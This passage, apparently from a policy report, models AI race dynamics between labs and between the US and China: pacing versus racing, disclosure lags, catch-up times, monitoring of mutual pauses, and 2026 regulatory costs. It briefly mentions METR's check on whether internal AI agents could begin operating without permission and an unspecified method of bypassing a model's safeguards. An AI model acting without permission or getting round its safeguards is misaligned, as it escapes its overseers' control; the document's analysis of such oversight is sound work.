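Cooperation is not always safe either. If firms are patient enough and can base their choices on the whole history of the race, they may take turns, with one racing above the threshold while the other waits. Both can earn more this way than by pacing, but the risk of disaster keeps building up. A regulator would be wrong to interpret each firm's waiting as caution.

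### Faster safety research and a common speed limit

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, since firms give up less growth by keeping to a threshold that rises quickly. With a 5% hazard, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 4% and 8%. Pacing becomes an equilibrium and is worth $71 billion to each firm, compared with $67 billion for racing.

But racing is still an equilibrium, so firms that already race have no reason to stop. A leader that slowed down alone would give up 8% of profit growth a year to avoid a 5% hazard. Racing would stop being an equilibrium only if g exceeded 0.875. Better safety research can therefore make a slowdown attractive to both firms without ending the race, because neither has reason to believe that the other would slow down too.

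A common speed limit could supply one. Fudenberg and Koh don't analyse such a limit, but replacing the top speed of 1 in their equations with a lower limit, m, changes the upper cutoff to (m − g)α. With a 15% hazard and g back at 0.5, the racing profile stops being an equilibrium once m falls below 0.875. Slowing both firms by just over an eighth is therefore enough, whereas holding them to the safety threshold would take a cut of one half. This is an inference from a very simple case, and like the result for high hazards, it relies on what a leader would do. Still, modest friction has a disproportionate effect here because it changes what the firms choose as well as how fast they can go.

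### Progress that a rival cannot see

So far, each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately. In Fudenberg and Koh's extension with hidden internal models, a firm's progress affects profits and danger, and becomes visible to its rival, only after a fixed lag, L.

A firm that secretly abandons pacing can now race for L years before its rival responds. It builds a lead of L(1 − g), and the rival can't close the gap by racing, because both firms have the same top speed.

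This example uses a hazard of 11% a year, just above the lower cutoff. The table gives a firm's value from the date its decision first affects its profits, which are then $10 billion a year.

| | Value of the firm |
|---|---|
| Both keep pacing | $50 billion |
| Cheating with a lag of 3 months | $48.8 billion |
| Cheating with a lag of 6 months | $49.9 billion |
| Cheating with a lag of 12 months | $52.1 billion |

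In this case, pacing survives only if the lag is at most about six months. At a 15% hazard, the limit rises to just over three years, and at 20% or above, pacing survives any lag. Below 10%, pacing fails however short the lag. Visibility therefore matters most when the firms see a danger only slightly greater than the growth they would give up.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through an embedded evaluator such as METR. This suggests that a rule's cost is a poor guide to its effect on the race. A law requiring this kind of disclosure might cost very little and slow nobody directly, but if it cut the lag from twelve months to three, it could make pacing possible where it had been impossible.

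Without such disclosure, a mandatory wait before release has the opposite effect. If the lag were already four months, a three-month wait would bring it to seven, and pacing would fail in the 11% case.

Disclosure alone would not be enough, however, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. Firms already racing could observe each other perfectly and keep racing. Amodei, whose company supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, now argues for going beyond transparency to binding rules modelled on aviation safety. The model supports this view if firms see too little danger to prefer pacing, or if nothing prompts them to switch.

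### What disclosure would have to show

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot fairly close to the arrangement in the model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about the pace of progress. METR was assessing whether AI agents inside the companies could start operating without permission, not verifying a slowdown.

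The pilot would have been a weak basis for pacing. Before approving the use of its non-public information, a company could leave without the public finding out, and companies could redact or anonymise what they had shared. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities, but a firm would need such comparisons to know whether its rival was keeping pace. The public report came out on 19 May, two months after the assessment ended.

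The frequency of reporting matters as well as access. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an Anthropic proposal under which developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. A firm that sped up just after one report might go unnoticed for almost six months, which is nearly the longest lag that pacing can tolerate at an 11% hazard. Evaluators working inside the company could notice much sooner. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) lists embedded evaluators with employee-like access among Amodei's five principles for legislation.

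### When better information backfires

*Racing to Ruin* gives a reason to doubt that better monitoring always helps. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. Fudenberg and Koh find that if news travels slowly enough, racing forever is self-enforcing and disaster is certain. If it travels fast enough, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but later than they would under perfect monitoring.

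Each firm would prefer to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. The sooner it can learn this, the less it loses by waiting. When each firm has only moderate confidence that its rival would ever stop, shortening the delay can at first destroy the equilibrium in which both stop immediately. Stopping early becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is fast enough for a firm to stop first and expect its rival to respond promptly. A small improvement in disclosure might therefore do harm even where a large one would help. This risk is smaller if firms can resume after a pause, because a firm then loses less by stopping first.

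*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that can publish verified evidence of a dangerous capability. Defenders use the warning to fix the problem, but a rival may take it as a sign that the lab is ahead and start its next training run sooner. Labs with a valuable lead have more to lose from this, so they stay silent more often.

Rewarding labs for such warnings has a mixed effect. Over part of the range in Ding's model, doubling a lab's benefit from reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival accelerate, so accelerations quadruple. The worry about rivals has some basis in fact. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

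Ding shows that voluntary warnings still lead to less total risk than silence, even after counting the rival's acceleration, if a lab's only reason to warn is to reduce the risk of an accident that would hurt it too. A confidential channel alongside public warnings can also sharply reduce the acceleration that each public warning provokes. For two firms trying to pace, an evaluator could go further and confirm only that each was keeping to the agreed speed, without publishing what either had found.

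## A leading country that slows while its rival does not

An evaluator can confirm that two American labs are keeping to an agreed speed, but American rules can't give evaluators access to a lab in China. US House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Anthropic argued in May that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid squandering their existing advantage, though its chief executive now wants to pace frontier AI development.

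The objection to slowing down alone is stronger in race models than in its slogan form. In Gan's single-lab model, the large reductions in risk came from a delay of about a year, and a country with a six-month lead may not be able to delay that long without being overtaken. If it is overtaken, it may gain little safety in return for losing the lead, because everyone then faces whatever risks the rival takes. Late in a fast takeoff, it might not have time to regain the lead.

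The objection that a country that slows down will lose its lead applies mainly to pauses and limits on research, since testing costs too little to erase a six-month lead. According to *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, most people who want a pause want a mutual one.

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, although the raw American lead is only about four to eight months. The estimate is longer because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. The group adds that the United States could speed up again if it was about to fall behind. It also says American labs cannot yet keep out a determined state, so racing might give China the most dangerous capabilities soon after American companies develop them, while a slowdown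 combined with a sprint on security could lengthen the lead.

The group thinks China might also slow down, because it too wants AI to be safe. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, Qi (2026) cites Chinese experts who see both sides of the American debate as attempts to contain China. This is weak evidence of what Beijing would do, but Americans who defend a slowdown by promising to preserve their lead may find it harder to persuade China to join.

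### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

Catch-up time is the number of months a follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped. Gan derives how it relates to the raw lead. Let G be the gap in capability. Each month the follower closes a fixed amount, a, through its own research, and a fraction, δ, of the remaining gap through diffusion. Once the leader halts, the gap changes at the rate

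dG/dt = −(a + δG).

A small piece of the gap, dG, takes dG/(a + δG) months to close. Adding up these times over the whole starting gap, G₀, gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

The ratio u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. If u is 4, the follower is getting four times as much progress from the leader as from its own work.

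If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, it was moving at a + δG₀ a month, so the raw lead is G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead leaves an expression that depends only on u:

T*/raw lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u.

For a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, this ratio must be 2, so u must be about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies 80% of the follower's progress and closes about 13% of the remaining gap each month. The follower slows as it gets closer because there is less left to copy. After six months, when it would have caught up at its old speed, 31% of the gap remains, and closing that takes another six months.

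Gan takes the one-year estimate from the AI Futures Project and works backwards to the amount of diffusion it implies, so this calculation does not independently support the estimate. For a one-year catch-up time, diffusion would have to supply 94% of China's progress if the raw lead were four months, and 58% if it were eight. With a six-month lead, the catch-up time is only 8.3 months if diffusion supplies half of China's progress, and six months if China copies nothing.

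Nobody has measured diffusion well enough to choose between these cases. The blog post *America First* suggests a useful statistic, the proportion of each foreign release that derives from the public capabilities of American models. It also describes its own speculation about unilateral pacing as having little empirical grounding.

### Followers with more compute

In the formula, the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed. In Gan's full model, that research speeds up as compute grows and models improve, and the initial diffusion share must be 81% to produce the same 12 months.

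A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up much faster. Suppose it is six months behind and copies nothing. Compute doubles every six months, so the leader did its last six months of work with half as much compute as the follower can now use for the same work. With a research elasticity of one half, twice the compute makes the follower about 1.4 times as fast as the leader was. The exact time is

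T = ln[1 + (1 − e^(−γL))/κ]/γ,

where L is the lag in months, γ is the growth rate of research speed that comes from growing compute, and κ is the follower's research speed relative to the leader's at the same capability and date. With L = 6, γ = ln 2/12 and κ = 1, the answer is 4.4 months. A follower with half the leader's compute has exactly what the leader had six months ago, so it needs six months.

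China has far less compute than the United States. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at about nine to one overall and about 3.5 to one between a leading American lab and a Chinese counterpart. At equal capability, the 3.5-to-one advantage would make the American lab's research about 1.9 times as fast. Parrack regards the compute advantage as the main reason the United States has room to pace, since it could give up part of its lead and still match China's research with a fraction of its own compute.

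Parrack's figures, however, suggest a catch-up time of less than a year. In Gan's calibration, the follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support. If China has a ninth of America's compute and puts the same share into research, its own research should run at about a third of the American speed. For similar followers, Gan finds catch-up times of 7.6 to 9.1 months. If American research is only 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research, the range is 6 to 7.6 months. The catch-up time may therefore be closer to eight months than to twelve, unless Chinese labs use their compute much less productively.

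### How slowly can the leader go?

If the leader slows to a steady speed v instead of stopping, the gap G changes at the rate v − a − δG and approaches (v − a)/δ. If v is at least a, the follower never catches up. If v is smaller, the follower eventually overtakes the leader unless the leader finishes first. Diffusion does not affect this threshold, because a follower that has caught up has nothing left to copy.

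In the six-month example, the follower's own research moves at about a fifth of the leader's original speed. The leader could therefore slow by almost 80% and stay ahead indefinitely, but its lead would become less useful. At half speed, the gap would shrink towards 37% of its original size and the catch-up time would fall from 12 months towards 6.8. At the threshold, the catch-up time would fall towards zero, so the leader would still be ahead, but any further pause would end its lead.

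In Gan's full model, the threshold is a research share of about 0.86%. That is well above the 0.06% that three domestic labs would choose under a common rule if they had no foreign rival. At 0.06%, the follower overtakes after 13.6 months.

The threshold rises in proportion to the follower's compute. With a nine-to-one advantage and equal initial research shares, it would be about 5.6%, slightly more than the 5% left for capability research under the AI Futures Project's minimum compute shares. Parrack suggests that the United States could extend its lead by spending twice as much on research as China. In Gan's model, a leader with twice the compute progresses 1.4 times as fast as the follower would through its own research alone. If diffusion supplies half of the follower's progress, the follower moves at twice the speed of its own research, which is faster than the leader. The leader would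 stay ahead, but the gap would shrink.

### Domestic rules with a racing follower

Gan also tests the domestic pacing rules against a follower that goes at full speed throughout. The follower gains safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed, and a catastrophe in either country counts as a global one. For the results in the table, Gan assumes that the danger ends everywhere once the first country completes the takeoff period. The third column shows how much of the global risk comes from the follower's AI.

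| Rule for the leader | Global chance of catastrophe | Part from the follower | Shortest catch-up time, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, both race | 80% | 13% | 9.9 |
| One-year pause, research compute moved to safety | 29% | 10% | 0 |
| Minimum shares, 5% for research and 25% for safety | 41% | 31% | 4.5 |
| Research share of 2.5%, usual safety share | 57% | 33% | 2.9 |
| Safety share of 25%, taken from customers | 57% | 16% | 9.9 |
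| One-year pause, all compute serving customers | 71% | 18% | 0 |
| Age limit on research models | 87% | 36% | 3.9 |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 47% | 1.5 |

The risk ceiling and the age limit each lowered the risk when Gan modelled a single lab. When a follower is racing the leader, they raise the global risk above that of an unrestricted race, because they delay the leader mainly when its models are already powerful. The follower then has time to build models that are almost as powerful, with less safety knowledge and no limit on its speed.

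Minimum compute shares do better because most of their delay comes early, while both countries' models are weaker. But a leader can also go too slowly under this rule. If it keeps the 25% safety share and cuts research from 5% to 0.85%, the takeoff period lasts 47 months and the global risk rises from 41% to 67%, nearly all of it from the follower.

This important result counts against risk ceilings, which the AI Futures Project prefers in principle, but it depends on the ceiling being rigid. Gan's ceiling stays the same whatever the follower does, whereas the AI Futures Project would relax its ceiling if China accelerated. The group also acknowledges that spending more time at lower capability levels may be better when rivals can easily steal or copy models.

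The one-year pause has the lowest risk in the table, but it uses up the entire lead. The leader restarts just as the follower catches up, so a government would have to know almost to the day when that would happen. If the follower needed only eight months, it would take the lead during the pause.

Policy could lengthen the catch-up time by making American models harder to copy or by restricting China's access to chips. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, a 10% cut in either diffusion or the follower's own research adds about 0.6 months. In the full model, halving diffusion extends the catch-up time to 14.9 months, and if the leader uses the extra time for a longer pause, the global risk falls from 29% to 18%. Slowing the follower's own research by 25% extends the catch-up time to 13.5 months and lowers the risk to 24%. Gan does not estimate the cost of either measure or assess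 whether it is feasible.

### A pause that both countries keep

If both countries stop, the pause can last longer than the leading country's lead. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes such a pause in detail. The group calls the scenario Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume it in 2040. Without their intervention, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

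Under Plan A, each country declares its compute and regulates its own companies. Inspectors count chips, and companies train models only in audited data centres. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, says in Axios' *First look* that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights".

Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan for the 80,000 Hours podcast, estimate that about 99% of relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. They estimate that the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. They say a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with declared projects. This is reassuring about hidden data centres, but less so about the kind of cheating Gan models, in which a government secretly restarts research in declared data centres.

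In Gan's calculations, a one-year mutual pause lowers the global risk to 27%, only slightly below the 29% if the leader alone pauses for a year. An agreement helps because it allows a longer pause. The risk falls to 7% after a two-year mutual pause and 2.3% after three years, provided both countries comply and continue safety research.

### Less time to answer a secret advance

During a mutual pause, the capability gap stays the same but installed compute keeps growing. After two years, both countries have 16 times as much compute, which makes a secret research programme four times as fast at any given capability but does not speed up diffusion. A follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, 5.74.

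Gan treats this catch-up time as the time the leader has to detect the advance and restart its own research. An inspection system that took ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, and the leader could not tell this from the visible gap.

To work out how much monitoring is enough, Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and another 4 for complete control over the outcome, which the two share equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one does and 40% if neither does. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. If both pause, each can expect 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

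- 1.0 for each country if both race;
- 3.2 for a country that secretly advances without a timely response;
- 0.6 for a country that keeps waiting while its rival advances.

A country is tempted to advance secretly because its payoff is 3.2 if it isn't caught in time, compared with 2.5 if it doesn't cheat. If inspectors do catch it in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. A 32% chance of timely detection removes the temptation because it lowers the expected payoff from cheating to 2.5.

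Suppose inspectors discover a continuing violation at a rate of m per month. Their chance of finding it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so deterrence requires mw to be at least 0.383. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, but monitoring reduces that gain by 27m, so neither will accept monitoring if 27m exceeds 1.5.

| Months into the pause | Months to respond | Detection rate needed, per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
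|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Once the payoff falls below 1.0, both countries would rather race than take on the burdens of the agreement. This happens at month 18.9 of the pause, when the response time falls below 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that date, but only on terms that neither country would accept.

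### Extending the agreement

Halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation possible until month 31.8. After that, the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up, so Gan's game no longer applies. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to resume research after detecting a violation, cooperation is possible only until month 10.9, rather than month 18.9.

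An agreement could also commit both countries to the same amount of safety research. In Gan's simulations of a three-year mutual pause, this cuts the remaining risk by about a third. Applying the same cut to the game's 10% risk raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. The countries can then put more resources into monitoring and have less reason to cheat, and the limit moves to month 25.5.

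Agreement is harder between near equals. A follower with the leader's compute and a six-month lag initially needs only 4.4 months to catch up, so deterrence takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. An agreement could not begin at the assumed cost, and at half that cost, by Gan's equations, it would last only about five months.

Plan A's five-year pause is longer than any of these limits. The countries could slow the decline in response time by restricting the growth of compute, and in Gan's model the decline would stop if compute stopped growing. The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" as part of Plan A, to guard against a burst of progress from unused compute. But Plan A's openness about research could make copying easier for a country that decides to cheat, which would shorten the response time.

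In this model, a country that cheats still has a 68% chance of succeeding under the lowest level of monitoring that deters cheating. To reduce that chance to 10% at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Even with enough monitoring to deter cheating, both countries racing remains an equilibrium, as it does for two firms that can see each other's progress.

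### How much depends on the countries' stakes?

The 18.9-month limit is only illustrative, since Gan has no evidence for the values that governments place on survival and control. If the leader expected to win 55% of the control in an open race instead of 50%, the follower would gain less from cooperation and the limit would fall to month 10.8. At 60%, it would fall to month 2.9. Gan also assumes the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that time shrinks as compute grows, the limit could fall to month 12.4.

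The game also assumes milder risks than Gan's own takeoff model, in which a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe and a three-year mutual pause has a 2.3% chance. Under the takeoff model's risks, the leader would at first rather let a cheating follower go ahead than join such a dangerous race. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. After 6.1 months, safety research has made a race safe enough for the threat to be credible, but cooperation is possible only until month 10.4.

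Cooperation also breaks down when the danger is lower. If a full-speed takeoff by one country carries a 25% risk, the threat to restart is credible immediately, but the countries gain so little from pausing that they stop paying for monitoring almost at once. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 5.3. A voluntary agreement in this model requires enough danger to make a pause worthwhile, but not so much that neither country would dare to restart in response to a violation.

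### Does the first arrival end the danger?

Most of the low figures for global risk assume that the first country to complete takeoff can eliminate the danger from the other country's AI, for example through a defensive intervention. If both countries instead continue until they complete takeoff, the risk from an unrestricted race is 99%. A one-year pause by the leader lowers it only to 94%, and minimum compute shares lower it to 86%. A two-year mutual pause leaves a 79% risk, compared with 7% under the first assumption, because the follower also completes takeoff, with less safety knowledge.

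Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that reaching superintelligence first would decide the outcome of the race. They cite analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived, and the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence. A country that came second might therefore be able to keep developing its own AI. The winner could also lose control of its AI.

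A leader that cannot shut down the follower's programme could still make it safer. When both countries run to completion and the leader pauses for one year, the risk is 62% if the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's at full speed. The risk is 47% if the follower keeps its slower research but adopts half of the leader's safety progress. This favours publishing safety research even when a rival can use it, as long as the published work does not also speed up the rival's progress on capabilities.

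The agreement game instead assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage once it passes the leader's frozen position, even if it has not completed takeoff. But in Gan's calibration, if the follower cheats from the start of a three-year pause and the leader does not respond until the scheduled restart, the leader still finishes first, in month 39.6. If only the first to finish gains a decisive advantage, the follower's cheating is not decisive and its shrinking catch-up time does not limit the agreement, though a secret advance by the leader could still break it.

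## How large real regulatory costs and delays are

In race models, the rules that change who wins are mostly long pauses or waits that recur in every cycle. Governments applied much milder rules to frontier AI in 2026, most of which concern documents, tests or early access around the time of a model's release. The harshest measure took two models off the market for 19 days.

### Early access and a forced withdrawal

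The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, of 2 June 2026, directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The framework covers only models that the director of the National Security Agency designates after a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order does not authorise a mandatory licence.

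Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* reports that officials had earlier considered a 90-day review. It adds that companies may feel they have little choice but to take part, because refusing could damage their reputations and attract national-security scrutiny.

The 30-day window applies before release, and the order doesn't stop a lab from using its new model or starting work on the next one while officials run their tests. The window may delay the launch by less than 30 days, because it could run alongside other pre-launch testing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes weeks of such testing for its model Fable 5 by the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations. But the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, so the general public might wait longer.

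Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department went much further by requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's Fable 5 or its sister model, Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement, set out in a letter to Anthropic, covered the company's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for every customer. They had been on general release for three days, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026).

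The government was concerned about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. On 26 June a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). According to FutureSearch, the company had by then added a filter that blocks the reported bypass more than 99% of the time, so the episode improved safety at least a little. Mythos 5 returned for American organisations (MLex, *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026).

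The withdrawal was a one-off delay to release that also affected research. Anthropic's foreign employees lost the right to use Mythos 5 for 14 days, and the second letter left the status of Fable 5 unresolved for another four days. The order didn't affect older models, so research presumably slowed but didn't stop. Even if it had stopped completely for all 18 days, the lab would have fallen only about 0.6 months behind.

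The lost sales are harder to estimate. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or about $127 million a day, according to figures from its share-sale filing reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If the two models would have brought in a tenth of that, which is a guess, 19 days without them cost about $240 million, or 2% of the quarter's revenue. Anthropic still made an operating profit of $974 million.

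OpenAI faced a milder version of this. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released its next models first to a small group of partners. According to Mayer Brown, the company called this a "short-term step" that should lead to wider availability within weeks.

### Laws that ask for documents

The EU AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

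The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order its provider to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For scale, 3% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 is about $1 billion.

Providers do not need the Commission's approval before release, so the delay is usually only the time that paperwork adds to a launch. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. In the worst case, a provider could lose its European sales indefinitely, but it could keep training new models.

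California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million:

- publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks;
- publishing a report on each new frontier model by the time of its release;
- sending the state a summary of the risks from internal use of models, normally every three months;
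- reporting critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

Each violation can cost a developer up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It is due to take effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

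Neither state makes a developer wait for permission, so neither law directly delays research, training or release. The Californian summaries of internal use could help officials notice a lab racing ahead in secret. But a rival lab would not see them, so they would do little to reassure two firms trying to slow down together.

### Compliance bills beside a lab's spending

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's operating expenses came to $17.5 billion in that quarter, or about $190 million a day. The $25 million testing cost from *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equals a little over three hours of that spending, and the maximum Californian penalty equals less than eight minutes.

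The higher estimate in that essay, 1% of training costs, is harder to compare with published accounts because they don't separate training from other research. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to a chart from R&D World, and 1% of that is $97 million. Price cuts and discounts reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, so ordinary competition cost it far more than either estimate of compliance costs.

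The accounts are also consistent with the claim that a fixed bill becomes a smaller share of spending over time. Operating expenses rose by 65% in a single quarter, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, so a bill that stayed the same would have lost nearly two-fifths of its share. Some of the increase came from a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, which has nothing to do with AI development.

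The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated costs for another part of the EU law, the rules for "high-risk" products such as software that screens job applicants. For a typical system worth €170,000, compliance would cost €6,000–7,000, and checking that it complied would cost another €3,000–7,500. Together that is 5–9% of the product's value, a serious expense for a small supplier. A company without a quality management system would also have to spend €193,000–330,000 to set one up. These figures are of little use for estimating costs at frontier labs, whose duties are different and whose budgets are thousands of times larger.

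The accounts also hint at what labs will pay to avoid waiting. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute in the third quarter under short-term contracts, which it said cost "significantly more" than long-term ones. It could have spent less by waiting for capacity it had already ordered. A company that makes that choice would probably much rather pay a $25 million bill than be delayed by a month.

Some safety measures lose a company customers as well as money. Although no law required it, Anthropic decided to keep Fable users' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, and said that this hurt its business with customers.

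### How fast compute and algorithms are improving

The models of a compute limit assume that a lab's compute doubles every six months. Several measurements are now relevant to that assumption, but they are of different quantities.

| What is growing | Growth in a year | Doubling time, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 |
| AI chips' capacity to run agents | 4.6× | 5.5 |
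| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | 6.0 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | 7.6 |
| Total computing capacity of AI chips | 2.6× | 8.7 |
| Efficiency of training algorithms, 2019–2026 | 2.5× | 8.9 |

The figure for training runs comes from Epoch AI, which gives a range of 4× to 6×. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known run, so its estimate may not reflect the latest models. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) gives both spending figures. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computers and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's rate agrees with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, which puts the company's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before.

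Spending can rise faster than compute. About half of Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill seems to have been for expensive short-term capacity, so the company's stock of usable compute probably grew by less than 4×. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total raw capacity of all AI chips grew by only 2.6×. A single lab's compute can grow faster than the total if the lab takes a larger share, but not for many years.

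In Gan's takeoff model, a tenfold cut in a lab's research share can delay takeoff by at most the time the lab's compute takes to grow tenfold. That is 20 months at Anthropic's rate of spending growth and 29 months at the growth rate for all chips.

The algorithmic figure follows from a measurement that Cunningham and colleagues report. The compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on a standard training measure fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the same improvements might reduce compute by a larger or smaller factor in frontier models.

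### AI-run research

How quickly a delay grows also depends on how much research AI systems can do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from mid-2026, describes a test in which the company gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52× in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. These results are evidence that models improved a lot at well-defined experiments within a year. However, the size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a gain in real training speed.

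Choosing what to investigate is a harder skill. Anthropic's researchers collected 129 moments when one of them had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and had another model judge whether the human's or the model's next step was better. The best model beat the human 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because the human had chosen poorly in every case, the researchers repeated the test on 127 moments when the human had chosen well. The models' steps were judged better in only about 20% of those cases.

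Choosing experiments better could offset a limit on compute. If AI helped a lab learn twice as much from each unit of compute, the lab could lose half its experimental compute without slowing down. Compute limits could therefore become less effective as AI takes over more of the research.

Anthropic said in a filing, quoted by Rijo, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a threshold in its voluntary safety policy.

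Anthropic found that human review of its code became a bottleneck as AI wrote more of it. A mandatory inspection might therefore add less delay than its length suggests, if it ran while other work was waiting for reviewers. But it might also take up the same reviewers' time and lengthen the queue.

### What is known about research elasticity

Nobody outside the labs can yet measure research elasticity, which Gan assumes to be one half. Cunningham and colleagues list the missing data: how labs divide their research spending among people, data, experiments and running models, how fast their algorithms improve, and how many of their technical advances come from AI.

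Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four labs from 2014 to 2024 to try to estimate whether extra research labour can replace compute for experiments. They fitted two versions of their equation. Labour and compute replace each other easily in one version, but barely do in the other, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments.

The effect of a rule that limits experiments depends on whether labour can replace compute, which a regulator choosing a limit today would have to guess. If labour can replace compute, a lab could keep going at nearly the same speed by using more researchers, human or artificial. Otherwise, the rule would slow the lab however many automated researchers it had.

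### How far behind are the followers?

Researchers most often measure the gap between closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, people often use this gap as a rough guide to the gap between the United States and China.

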